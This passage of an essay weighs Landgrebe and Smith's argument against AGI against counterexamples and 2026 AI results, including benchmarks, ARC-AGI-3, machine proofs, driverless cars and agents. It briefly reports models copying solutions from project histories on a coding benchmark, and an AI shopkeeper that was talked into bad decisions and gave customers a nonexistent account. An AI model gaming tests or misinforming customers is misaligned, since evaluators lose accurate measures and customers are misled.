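The argument about evolution has a similar gap. A simulation of the atoms, however impractical, would not need a new variable for a swim bladder, just as it would not need one for a child's new game. Longo and his co-authors also appeal to chance, including quantum events that cause mutations. Chance would prevent a simulation from reproducing the actual history of life, but the simulation could still produce another possible history with its own novelties.

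### From algorithms to machines

Some machines have already found uses that their designers did not list. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Their program varied the connections between transistors on a real circuit board, kept the versions that scored best, and repeated the process. Some of the winning circuits had become radio receivers instead of oscillators, and used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers.

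Bird and Layzell's program had no representation of radio waves or aerials. Part of the board acquired a new function because it happened to help, much as the lung did in the swim bladder example. Roli and his co-authors could reply that the novelty came from the physical board, not the algorithm. But every robot also acts in the physical world, and its program can try things and respond to the results without listing everything that might happen.

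Other evidence concerns everyday objects. In 2023 Mengdi Xu and colleagues used a language model to plan the actions of robots, and a four-legged robot used a surfboard as a bridge between two sofas. In the same year Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human answers were as good or better. The chatbots' training texts no doubt described many odd uses of rope, so their scores are weaker evidence than the radio. In 2024 Yufei Tian and colleagues tested language models on problems that required unusual uses of objects, and the models often proposed physically impossible actions.

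These results refute the claim that algorithms cannot find new affordances, but they don't show that machines find them as reliably as people do.

The biologist Michael Levin made a broader reply in a 2025 essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*. He agrees that no formal description captures everything about an organism, but says the same is true of machines. Bird and Layzell, for example, could not have told from a list of the board's switches and their settings that they had built a radio receiver.

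### Relevance and staying alive

Jaeger and colleagues move the argument from finding uses to noticing what matters, an ability they call "relevance realisation". When a hospital basement floods, for example, the administrator thinks of the emergency generator down there and ignores the colour of the walls. They argue that an algorithm works in a "small world" where someone has already defined the problem, while an organism lives in a "large world" and has to define its own problems. They conclude that no algorithm can completely capture relevance realisation, and that cognition is therefore not computational.

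A program that follows explicit rules does face this difficulty. If it must check each fact for relevance, it has endless facts to check, and if it uses further rules to decide which facts to check, it needs a way to choose those rules. Researchers have called versions of this difficulty the "frame problem" since 1969. But a trained network does not have to consider the colour of the walls and reject it, because training can set its weights so that the colour has almost no effect on the output. The network may also give too little weight to the generator, but so may a tired administrator, and experiments are needed to find out how often each makes such mistakes.

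Jaeger and colleagues trace relevance to the kind of organisation that Rosen described. They argue that things matter to an organism, even a bacterium, because it has to keep rebuilding itself or die. This is a plausible account of why food matters to a bacterium, but biologists can model much of how a bacterium responds to food. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler modelled the signalling network that *E. coli* uses to swim towards nutrients. They predicted that the network would still adjust precisely to a new background level of a chemical even if the amounts of its proteins varied widely. Uri Alon and colleagues confirmed this by experiment two years later. The model doesn't explain how nutrients came to matter, but neither a bacterium nor a machine would need that explanation to find them.

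A computer program does not have to find food to keep existing, and Jaeger and colleagues may be right that it therefore has no goals of its own. Landgrebe and Smith similarly wrote in 2024 that computers can never have a will. But the hospital's owners could give a machine the goal of running the hospital. If it coped as well as a person, it would be an AGI by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, wherever its goal came from.

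### How these arguments differ from Landgrebe and Smith's

Landgrebe and Smith agree with Longo, Kauffman and Jaeger that living systems keep gaining new variables, so nobody can fix a phase space for these systems in advance. All five also regard handling novelty as the mark of intelligence.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that cognition is not computational, which is incompatible with Landgrebe and Smith's concession about computability. Landgrebe and Smith could withdraw the concession and adopt the biologists' argument, but they would then need the missing proof of uncomputability. If they keep the concession, they can still use the swim bladder and screwdriver examples as evidence of how hard the modelling is.

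The evolved radio also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's 2024 claim that a machine cannot have evolutionary properties because engineers build it on a model with a constant phase space. Bird and Layzell's program worked with a fixed set of switches, yet the circuit came to depend on radio waves, which were not in their model. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the receiver is still a logic system because physicists can now explain it completely. But the designers got a working receiver without that explanation, which came later.

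## Applying the argument to cases whose answer is known

The existence of Bird and Layzell's evolved radio is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. If premises imply that something is impossible but it exists, at least one of them is false. Philosophers say that such an argument "proves too much".

In the eleventh century the monk Gaunilo used this test on Anselm of Canterbury's proof that God exists. Anselm had argued that God is the greatest conceivable being, and that a being who existed only in the mind would be less great than one who also existed in reality. Gaunilo answered that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. His example suggests that Anselm made a mistake, but it doesn't show where. Anselm complained that Gaunilo had attacked a definition of God that Anselm never used.

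Landgrebe and Smith can make the same complaint about many counterexamples. They don't claim that nobody can model a complex system at all, which a good weather forecast would refute. Nor do they say that the workings of a complex system are uncomputable, or that an AGI would have to be a perfect copy of a brain. A model would contradict B2 only if it emulated a complex system about as well as an AGI requires. No undisputed case comes near that standard, so familiar cases mostly test the more general claims that Landgrebe and Smith use to support their premises.

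### The argument on page 116

The book also contains a short deductive argument for B2, which Simon quotes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. It begins with the fact that any program is equivalent to a recursive function, which is a combination of a few basic operations on whole numbers. These operations include adding 1 and repeating an operation a given number of times. For example, a program can add 3 to 5 by adding 1 to 5 three times.

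Landgrebe and Smith say that every combination of such functions is a model of a logic system, even if someone uses it to approximate a complex one. When the program runs, it becomes a process of the computer, which is a logic system and not part of the complex system. They conclude that no computable model of a complex system can be adequate and synoptic. If they were right, they could establish B2 without evidence about ergodicity or brains.

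Simon objects that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "model", and so confuse the thing that represents with what it represents. A concrete model, or mock-up, represents something by resembling it, as a model aeroplane does. Every object is a perfect mock-up of itself. Simon calls this a "Lagadonian" model, a term that goes back to the sages in *Gulliver's Travels* who carry objects around to show each other instead of speaking. A mathematical model represents something through its numbers, regardless of what carries out the calculation. A computer process can therefore be a mathematical model of a hurricane even if it is a perfect mock-up only of itself.

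Tide tables show how much their argument would rule out. The sea is turbulent, full of living things, and driven by energy from outside. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine of wheels and pulleys that predicted the tide at a port by adding up waves:

h(t) = h₀ + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

In this formula, h is the height of the water at time t, h₀ is the average height, and the size and timing of each wave come from past measurements at the port. Suppose the Moon's main wave repeats every 12.42 hours and reaches 2 metres above average, while the Sun's repeats every 12 hours and reaches 0.7 metres. When their peaks coincide, high water is 2.7 metres above average. About a week later, the Moon's peak coincides with the Sun's trough, and high water is 1.3 metres above average.

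Kelvin's brass wheels were a logic system and not part of the sea, yet tide predictions of this kind are accurate enough for a captain to know when a ship can enter harbour, unless a storm raises the water level. The book defines a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for its purpose. The argument on page 116 depends only on what a computer is, so if it fails for tides, it gives no reason to expect computer models of brains to fail. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that an AGI has to meet much harder requirements than a tide table, but the argument doesn't depend on those requirements.

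In 2023, Landgrebe and Smith drew the milder conclusion that logic systems can emulate complex ones only partially. This conclusion has the same fault. A tide table is partial because it leaves out the weather, and it would be just as partial if a person had calculated it by hand.

Simon also questions the book's claim that a computable model must be "isomorphic" to an algorithm, meaning that the two share a structure. A computer can compute the same function as another system without working in the same way. Someone might argue from this difference that intelligence requires special hardware, such as an analogue device, but Simon finds that argument less convincing for intelligence than for consciousness.

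### The Game of Life

Simon's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a grid of cells. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. All other cells are dead at the next step.

In a row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while the end ones have only one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three live neighbours each, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, and the next step turns it back. A row of five live cells becomes four separate groups like this after six steps, and these keep flipping for ever. But five live cells in a more compact shape, the R-pentomino, take 1,103 steps to settle. The pattern then has 116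 live cells, some of them in small shapes that travel away for ever.

Nobody could guess those numbers from the rules. People can also build a working computer out of Life patterns, so the halting problem applies here. No single method can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

Landgrebe and Smith say that Conway's Game of Life resembles a complex system only in its output. They compare it to Penrose tilings, in which a few shapes of tile cover a surface in a pattern that never repeats exactly. They have a good case, because Life's grid and rules never change and it needs no energy supply. However, changing one cell can alter the whole later pattern, which looks much like chaos, and chaos alone makes a system complex on the reading that requires only one property.

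The example is more damaging to the idea that computers cannot reproduce what people cannot predict. If an adequate model must predict a system's behaviour without running through every step, then Life in general has no adequate model, yet a short program reproduces it exactly. If running through every step is allowed, that program is itself an adequate model of a system that nobody can predict any faster.

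Programmers can do this because Conway wrote down the rules. Nobody has such rules for a brain, so Life does not refute B2. Simon concludes only that the argument on page 116 is not enough to support the book's case, and he grants B2 for the sake of discussion.

### Aircraft and asteroids

Airliners fly safely through turbulence, although Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can compute turbulent flows. Designers don't need to predict every eddy. They estimate how hard a gust could push the wings and make the wings strong enough to withstand it. An upward gust changes the angle at which air meets the wing, which adds lift. As a fraction of the aircraft's weight, the extra lift is roughly

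ρVaw / 2L

Here ρ is the density of the air (0.4 kilograms per cubic metre at cruising height), V is the aircraft's speed (230 metres per second), and w is the speed of the gust. The number a, about 5, measures how strongly lift responds to the angle at which the air meets the wing, and L is the aircraft's weight per square metre of wing, about 6,000 newtons. A gust of 10 metres per second then adds 0.38 times the aircraft's weight to the load on the wings, so they briefly carry 1.38 times its weight. Certification rules require an airliner's wings to withstand at least 2.5 times its weight, plus a 50 percent safety margin.

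Landgrebe and Smith can easily answer the aircraft case. The wings have to stay on, and a rough estimate of the gusts is enough for that. Aircraft therefore don't contradict B2, which concerns a much more demanding requirement.

They can say the same about the asteroid missions that Simon cites. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across and 7 million miles away, at 14,000 miles an hour. Nobody could predict exactly how much the impact would shorten the time Dimorphos took to orbit a larger asteroid, partly because that depended on how much rubble flew off. NASA had defined success as a reduction of at least 73 seconds, and the actual reduction was about 33 minutes.

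The other mission, OSIRIS-REx, collected a sample from an asteroid about 200 million miles away. The surface was much rougher than the mission's planners had expected. The spacecraft navigated down to it by comparing camera images with a map the team had made after it arrived. A machine that can observe and correct its course needs a less accurate forecast than one that can't. An AGI could also correct itself as it operated, so its designers wouldn't have to predict everything it might encounter.

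Simon says that successful approximations contradict the literal claim that complex systems have no adequate models, but not its main point, because nobody can guarantee a good enough approximation in every case. Asteroids are also fairly easy to model, because the bodies involved stay the same, but he notes that even NASA can't consistently beat the stock market.

### Science in general

Rapaport applies the argument to science as a whole. He quotes the book's claim that most natural processes have no equations that describe, explain or predict them accurately (p. 119). He suggests that this reasoning would rule out a scientific theory of anything in the physical world. Yet scientists understand many things well enough, and people build steam engines and computers, which are the book's own examples of systems that can't be analysed mathematically. The objection is more pressing now that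 Landgrebe and Smith count all of nature as complex.

Landgrebe and Smith answered in 2024 that physicists succeed by finding simplified models, which are hard to find and cover only a tiny sample of complex systems. Because they accept partial models, the success of science refutes only an unqualified version of B2, which they don't hold.

Landgrebe and Smith have sometimes underestimated those partial models, however. In 2021 they wrote that people can model patterns such as breathing and heartbeat, but not with differential equations. Denis Noble had modelled the heartbeat with differential equations in 1960, adapting the ones Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used in 1952 to describe the nerve impulse of a squid. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated that the impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured 21.2.

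Rapaport also draws on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argues that physics deals with the real world only in combination with other sciences, engineering and practical knowledge. An aircraft company, for instance, uses separate models for airflow, metal fatigue and engine wear. An AGI might likewise use many partial models instead of one that covers everything. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the parts of a complex system affect one another too strongly to be modelled separately, but this is true of only some systems.

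### Evolution and childhood

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can soon produce it too, unless something prevents them. Landgrebe and Smith deny that evolution and human activity are equivalent in this way. They say that intelligence arose through an immense series of mostly chance events, among organisms with a built-in drive to survive and reproduce. Nobody knows how to engineer that drive or reproduce the pressures of natural selection, except in artificial conditions such as a Petri dish. They add that anyone who could emulate evolution wouldn't need to, because intelligent life is less complex than evolution and would be easier to emulate directly.

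Most of this reply is fair. B1 is about engineers who write software, so a brain that nobody engineered doesn't contradict it. The last point is weak, because it can be easier to set up a process of selection than to design what the process produces. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia in which he let only the tamest silver foxes breed. By the sixth generation some pups sought out people and whimpered for their attention. Belyaev had no model of a fox's brain and couldn't have designed a tame one. But he started with foxes, which already had brains and the drive to survive, whereas Bird and Layzell started with a circuit board and got only a radio.

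Childhood is another process that produces intelligence without a model of it. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested programming a child's mind and educating it instead of programming an adult mind. He hoped a child's brain would contain so little mechanism that it would be easy to program, which now seems optimistic. Rapaport revives the suggestion and asks why an AGI would have to be complete as soon as it was programmed.

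Landgrebe and Smith write in the book that machines don't learn as people and animals do, but merely compute algorithms from the theory of optimisation. Rapaport answers that human learning may also be computation, and neither side has settled whether it is. The example of children shows that a teacher doesn't need a model of a suitable learner, but it doesn't show whether engineers can build such a learner.

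### Devices built by trial and error

Landgrebe and Smith claim that people can always make a nearly exact model of a working device, even one built by trial and error. This would give them an argument against reaching AGI by trial and error. Suppose that trial and error produced a machine that emulated the human neurocognitive system. Someone could then make an accurate model of the machine, which would also predict the behaviour of that system. According to B2, no such model is possible, so trial and error could never produce the machine. The reasoning is valid, but it applies only to a machine that emulates the brain. A model of a machine that ran a hospital in its own way would predict only that machine's behaviour.

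Engineers also don't always need a model before they build something, even if someone can make one afterwards. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. People built and improved steam engines for more than a century before 1824, when Sadi Carnot published his theory of the work such engines could do. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson put thermodynamics on a firm footing around 1850.

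In a 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that there must be some way of testing a machine, but that it need not be mathematical. They gave the example of tyres, saying that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car or an aircraft. In the same reply, they defended B1 by saying that engineers need a predictive model of the artefact. If they are right about tyres, that defence is false, because engineers do build cars that stop within a required distance.

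Tyre engineers in fact use a formula associated with Hans Pacejka:

F = D sin(C arctan(Bs − E(Bs − arctan(Bs))))

Here F is the braking force, s measures how much the tyre slips, and engineers choose B, C, D and E to fit their measurements. They call it the "magic formula" because it isn't derived from the physics of rubber. If a fitted formula counts as a mathematical model, then a network that fits its data well should count too. If it doesn't, then engineers build reliable brakes without a model, and Landgrebe and Smith lose their main reason for B1. They could reply that a tyre's behaviour stays much the same over time, while people keep meeting new situations. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns changes in the data rather than whether engineers need a model.

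Doctors have used general anaesthesia, which acts on the brain itself, since the 1840s, though nobody fully understands how the drugs remove consciousness. Anaesthetists rely on measured effects, such as the concentration of a gas at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon makes a cut. This contradicts the book's general statement that models of complex systems can't yield predictions reliable enough for technology. Landgrebe and Smith could add anaesthetics to their exceptions, alongside antibiotics. Anaesthesia does not refute B2, because switching consciousness off is much easier than reproducing what a conscious person can do.

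### Which cases count against the argument

| Case | Claim tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tide tables | A logic system can't adequately model a complex one | Refutes the argument on page 116 |
| Game of Life | A computer can't reproduce behaviour that nobody can predict by a shortcut | Refutes this claim, but not B2, because the rules are known |
| Steam engines and tyres | Engineers need a mathematical model of whatever they build | Refutes this claim, unless later or fitted models count |
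| Anaesthesia | Predictions about complex systems are too unreliable for technology | Refutes this claim as a general rule |
| Aircraft, asteroid missions and most of science | Complex systems have no adequate models | Landgrebe and Smith can answer that approximations meet these requirements |
| Natural evolution and human childhood | Intelligence can arise only from a model | Landgrebe and Smith can answer that their requirement applies only to engineers |
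| Many partial models working together | An AGI needs one model of the whole system | Undecided |
| A machine that people evolve or bring up | Engineers can't reach AGI without a model of intelligence | Undecided |

If Landgrebe and Smith answer a case by saying that the task needs only a modest model, they have to explain why running a hospital would need a much better model than flying an aircraft through a storm. Complexity alone can't explain the difference, because the storm is complex too. Their best explanation is that a hospital keeps presenting new kinds of problem, while a storm mostly presents stronger or weaker gusts. People can test whether machines can deal with new kinds of problem.

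## Weighing what AI systems do in 2026

One machine that met the book's definition of AGI would refute the claim that AGI is impossible, but a failed test is little evidence for the claim, because people who think AGI is possible also expect most machines to fail.

Suppose a reader gives C an even chance of being true and picks a hard test that any machine would fail if C is true. If the reader thinks today's machines would have a 90 per cent chance of failing even if C is false, a failure raises the probability of C only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the reader instead thinks they would have a 90 per cent chance of passing if C is false, a failure raises it to 91 per cent. So failures are good evidence for C only where people who reject C had reason to expect success.

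An AI system's success counts against Landgrebe and Smith's argument only if their claims rule it out. They accept that narrow AI can outdo people, so a high score isn't enough. The task must also be new, open-ended and absent from the machine's training.

### The case against benchmarks

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith argued that benchmark scores can't establish general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real open-source programs. A model writes a repair for each fault, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

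Most of these flaws made scores too low. In more than a third of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the description, such as a function's name, and so rejected correct repairs. If nobody could fairly solve any of the 82 flawed problems, the highest fair score would be 83.6 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

Scores were too high because test material had leaked into the training data, a problem called contamination. Every model that OpenAI tested for contamination could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, it used information from its training data about a later release of the software, which had added the setting that the hidden tests required.

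Landgrebe and Smith contrast these scores with about 23 per cent for leading models on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, though they grant that its tasks are harder. That figure was out of date when they published it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Those scores are for the 731 public tasks, so the 23 per cent apparently doesn't come from the held-out commercial code that Landgrebe and Smith connect it with.

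But the newer test also has faults they could have cited. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates this to 8 July. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 per cent were unsolvable. If 30 tasks in 100 are broken, a model that passes 80 must have passed at least 10 broken ones. Some tasks had checks that were too lenient, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

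Landgrebe and Smith also criticise Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They quote a passage from *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), but their reference list credits it to a paper about protecting human cognition. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model before a release, and that companies could keep the weaker scores private. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be too high. If luck typically moves a rating by 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of the site's data in a model's training data from 0 to 70 per cent lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

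These are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They are a reason to distrust scores, but they don't show that there is any ability machines can't have.

### A prediction about renewed tests

Landgrebe and Smith expect a test to confirm their prediction about sequences absent from training if its data are non-ergodic, kept out of training, constantly renewed and hard to optimise for. They think the puzzle experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) already make the machines' failure obvious.

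Those experiments used models from early 2025, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. Even a tiny error rate also makes failure likely on a long puzzle. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right has a 36 per cent chance of completing the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, which takes 1,023 moves. With 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves, it has almost no chance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps by dividing the task into very small parts and settling each part by a vote among repeated answers from language models. A person would also want a computer for a task that long, and *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) finds that leading models stay accurate over long chains of reasoning if they can run code.

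ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games, comes much closer to the test that Landgrebe and Smith describe, although they don't mention it. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of coloured cells and, without instructions, has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games differed, the designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be at most half as long as two separate programs. Humans can solve every game, and a player's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with humans.

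The data are even non-ergodic in one sense. A player stays in one game, like someone who picks a coin once and keeps it, so we can learn little about the other games from the history of that one.

When the test opened in March 2026, leading AI systems scored 0.26 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026). The later figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its results page, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

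| Model | Result reported in | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October to December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November to December 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November to December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, with one in which it also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves. No leading model had got past the first level of one game in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. The earlier failures were partly failures of memory, which engineers could fix without changing the model.

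GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize published that result five weeks before Landgrebe and Smith's essay appeared. Several smaller models still scored below 6 per cent in the autumn, but anyone who had cited the March score as evidence for C would have lost that evidence within six months.

Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that AI companies may have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used their colour numbering without being told it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by the knowledge they had covered. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make the private games differ from the public ones, but nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on.

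A stronger reply is that the games are logic systems, since their rules stay fixed and nothing happens until the player acts. But the Tower of Hanoi has fixed rules too. If Landgrebe and Smith exclude ARC-AGI-3 for this reason, they also can't cite the puzzle experiments as confirmation of their prediction.

The results count against A2, since the models matched people at learning unfamiliar games without emulating a brain. They also weaken the defence of B2 that relies on what is missing from training data. If the models also matched people in games with human opponents, real-time events and rules that change without warning, that would count much more heavily against Landgrebe and Smith. The next version of the test, due in early 2027, is supposed to require invention.

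### Proofs that nobody had written

The solution to an open mathematical problem can't have leaked into the training data, because no solution existed. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that if a network stays in one piece when any single link is removed, some collection of loops together passes along every link exactly twice. In the network formed by the edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out.

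A proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a persuasive style can't get an invalid proof accepted. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

Earlier, in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved one of Paul Erdős's problems about factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their proof is short and was checked by computer. The product 5! × 7! divides 10! × 2!, even though 5 + 7 is 2 more than 10. The problem is whether a! × b! can divide n! × (a + b − n)! for infinitely many n when the excess, a + b − n, is larger than a chosen multiple of the logarithm of n. Neither a nor b may be too close to 0 or n.

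The proof sets a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m, so that k is the excess. The task is then to find m such that

(m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m)

where "x choose y" is the number of ways to pick y things from x. In the example, m = 5 and k = 2, and 21 divides 252.

Ernst Kummer's 1852 theorem turns this into a question about carrying digits. The number of times a prime p divides (x + y choose x) equals the number of carries in adding x and y in base p. So, for every prime p, doubling m in base p must produce at least as many carries as adding k to m. In base 3, for instance, 5 is written 12. Doubling it produces two carries, and adding 2 produces one.

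For any prime p of at least 2k, adding k to m never produces more carries than doubling m. Adding k produces a carry only if the last digit of m is at least p − k, which is at least half of p, so doubling that digit also produces a carry. The carry can continue only through digits equal to p − 1, and these also carry when doubled. For smaller primes, about half the digits of a typical large number carry when doubled, while adding a small k rarely causes a long run of carries. Counting the exceptions shows that every sufficiently high range contains an m that works for all the small primes.

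Kevin Barreto ran the two systems, and people had posed the problem and clarified its wording. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that Kummer's theorem was in the training material and that the proof combines known methods. But people also find many of their proofs by combining known methods. This combination was new, so the proof, like the Navier–Stokes one, counts against the prediction as Landgrebe and Smith worded it.

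Landgrebe and Smith probably have something less orderly than mathematics in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes fields where a machine can get an exact verdict on each attempt from fields where it can't. Mathematics has proof checkers to give such verdicts, but a hospital has no equivalent. The proofs therefore count against A2 only for mathematics, and further proofs, however hard, could not refute C by themselves. Still, the existing proofs make it harder to dismiss today's systems as Landgrebe and Smith dismissed AlphaGo, on the grounds that it couldn't solve new kinds of problem.

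### Cars, robots and software agents

Driverless cars have to deal with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, all of them complex systems by the book's definition. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel to estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

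Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, and the distance driven was too short to compare death rates. Driving in the United States results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one death would be expected over that distance. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

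The cars also depend on help from remote staff. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. The taxis could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many did so at once that some stood blocking the streets. Waymo suspended the service. In the same month it recalled its software because taxis had driven past stopped school buses in several cases.

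The blackout is a good example of what Landgrebe and Smith mean by a distribution shift, because the taxis had encountered dark junctions before but not a whole city of them. They can also say that a taxi with a limited service area and remote staff is narrow AI. Even so, the crash figures count against the view that a car needs a predictive model of the people around it, or a mathematical proof of safety, to drive about as safely as people do. A similar record in unfamiliar towns and bad weather, without remote help, would refute their doubts about cars but not C, because driving is only one kind of task.

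Household robots test Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could ever obtain training data for practical intelligence. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. After training in about 100 different places, the robots did almost as well as a version trained in the test homes, though they sometimes couldn't manage unfamiliar drawer handles. Another company, 1X, began taking orders for a household robot that October and planned to have remote operators guide it through chores it hadn't learned. Tidying, like walking, is only a small part of practical intelligence. If robots did general housekeeping in strangers' homes for several months with no operator, that would be a serious problem for the claim.

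Software agents, language models that use tools to carry out long tasks, already do large projects. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that 16 agents had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The 100,000-line compiler cost about $20,000 and could build the Linux operating system, though it relied on an existing compiler for one part of the job, and Carlini had designed the tests that guided the agents. Landgrebe and Smith say that such agents ignore the wider design of a program and cause failures in use. They cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 but give no error rate, and they accept that the tools are very effective when people review the output carefully. They could also point out that the training data contain many compilers.

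Running a business is closer to the hospital example. In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its office for about a month, while people did the physical work. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave in to requests for discounts and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Later that year, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the shop mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk Claude into bad decisions. Landgrebe and Smith would expect such weaknesses to last, because customers keep inventing new tricks. If a machine ran a range of businesses for years about as well as competent managers, with no more help than they get, it would be very hard to deny that it met the coping half of their definition, and C would be false.
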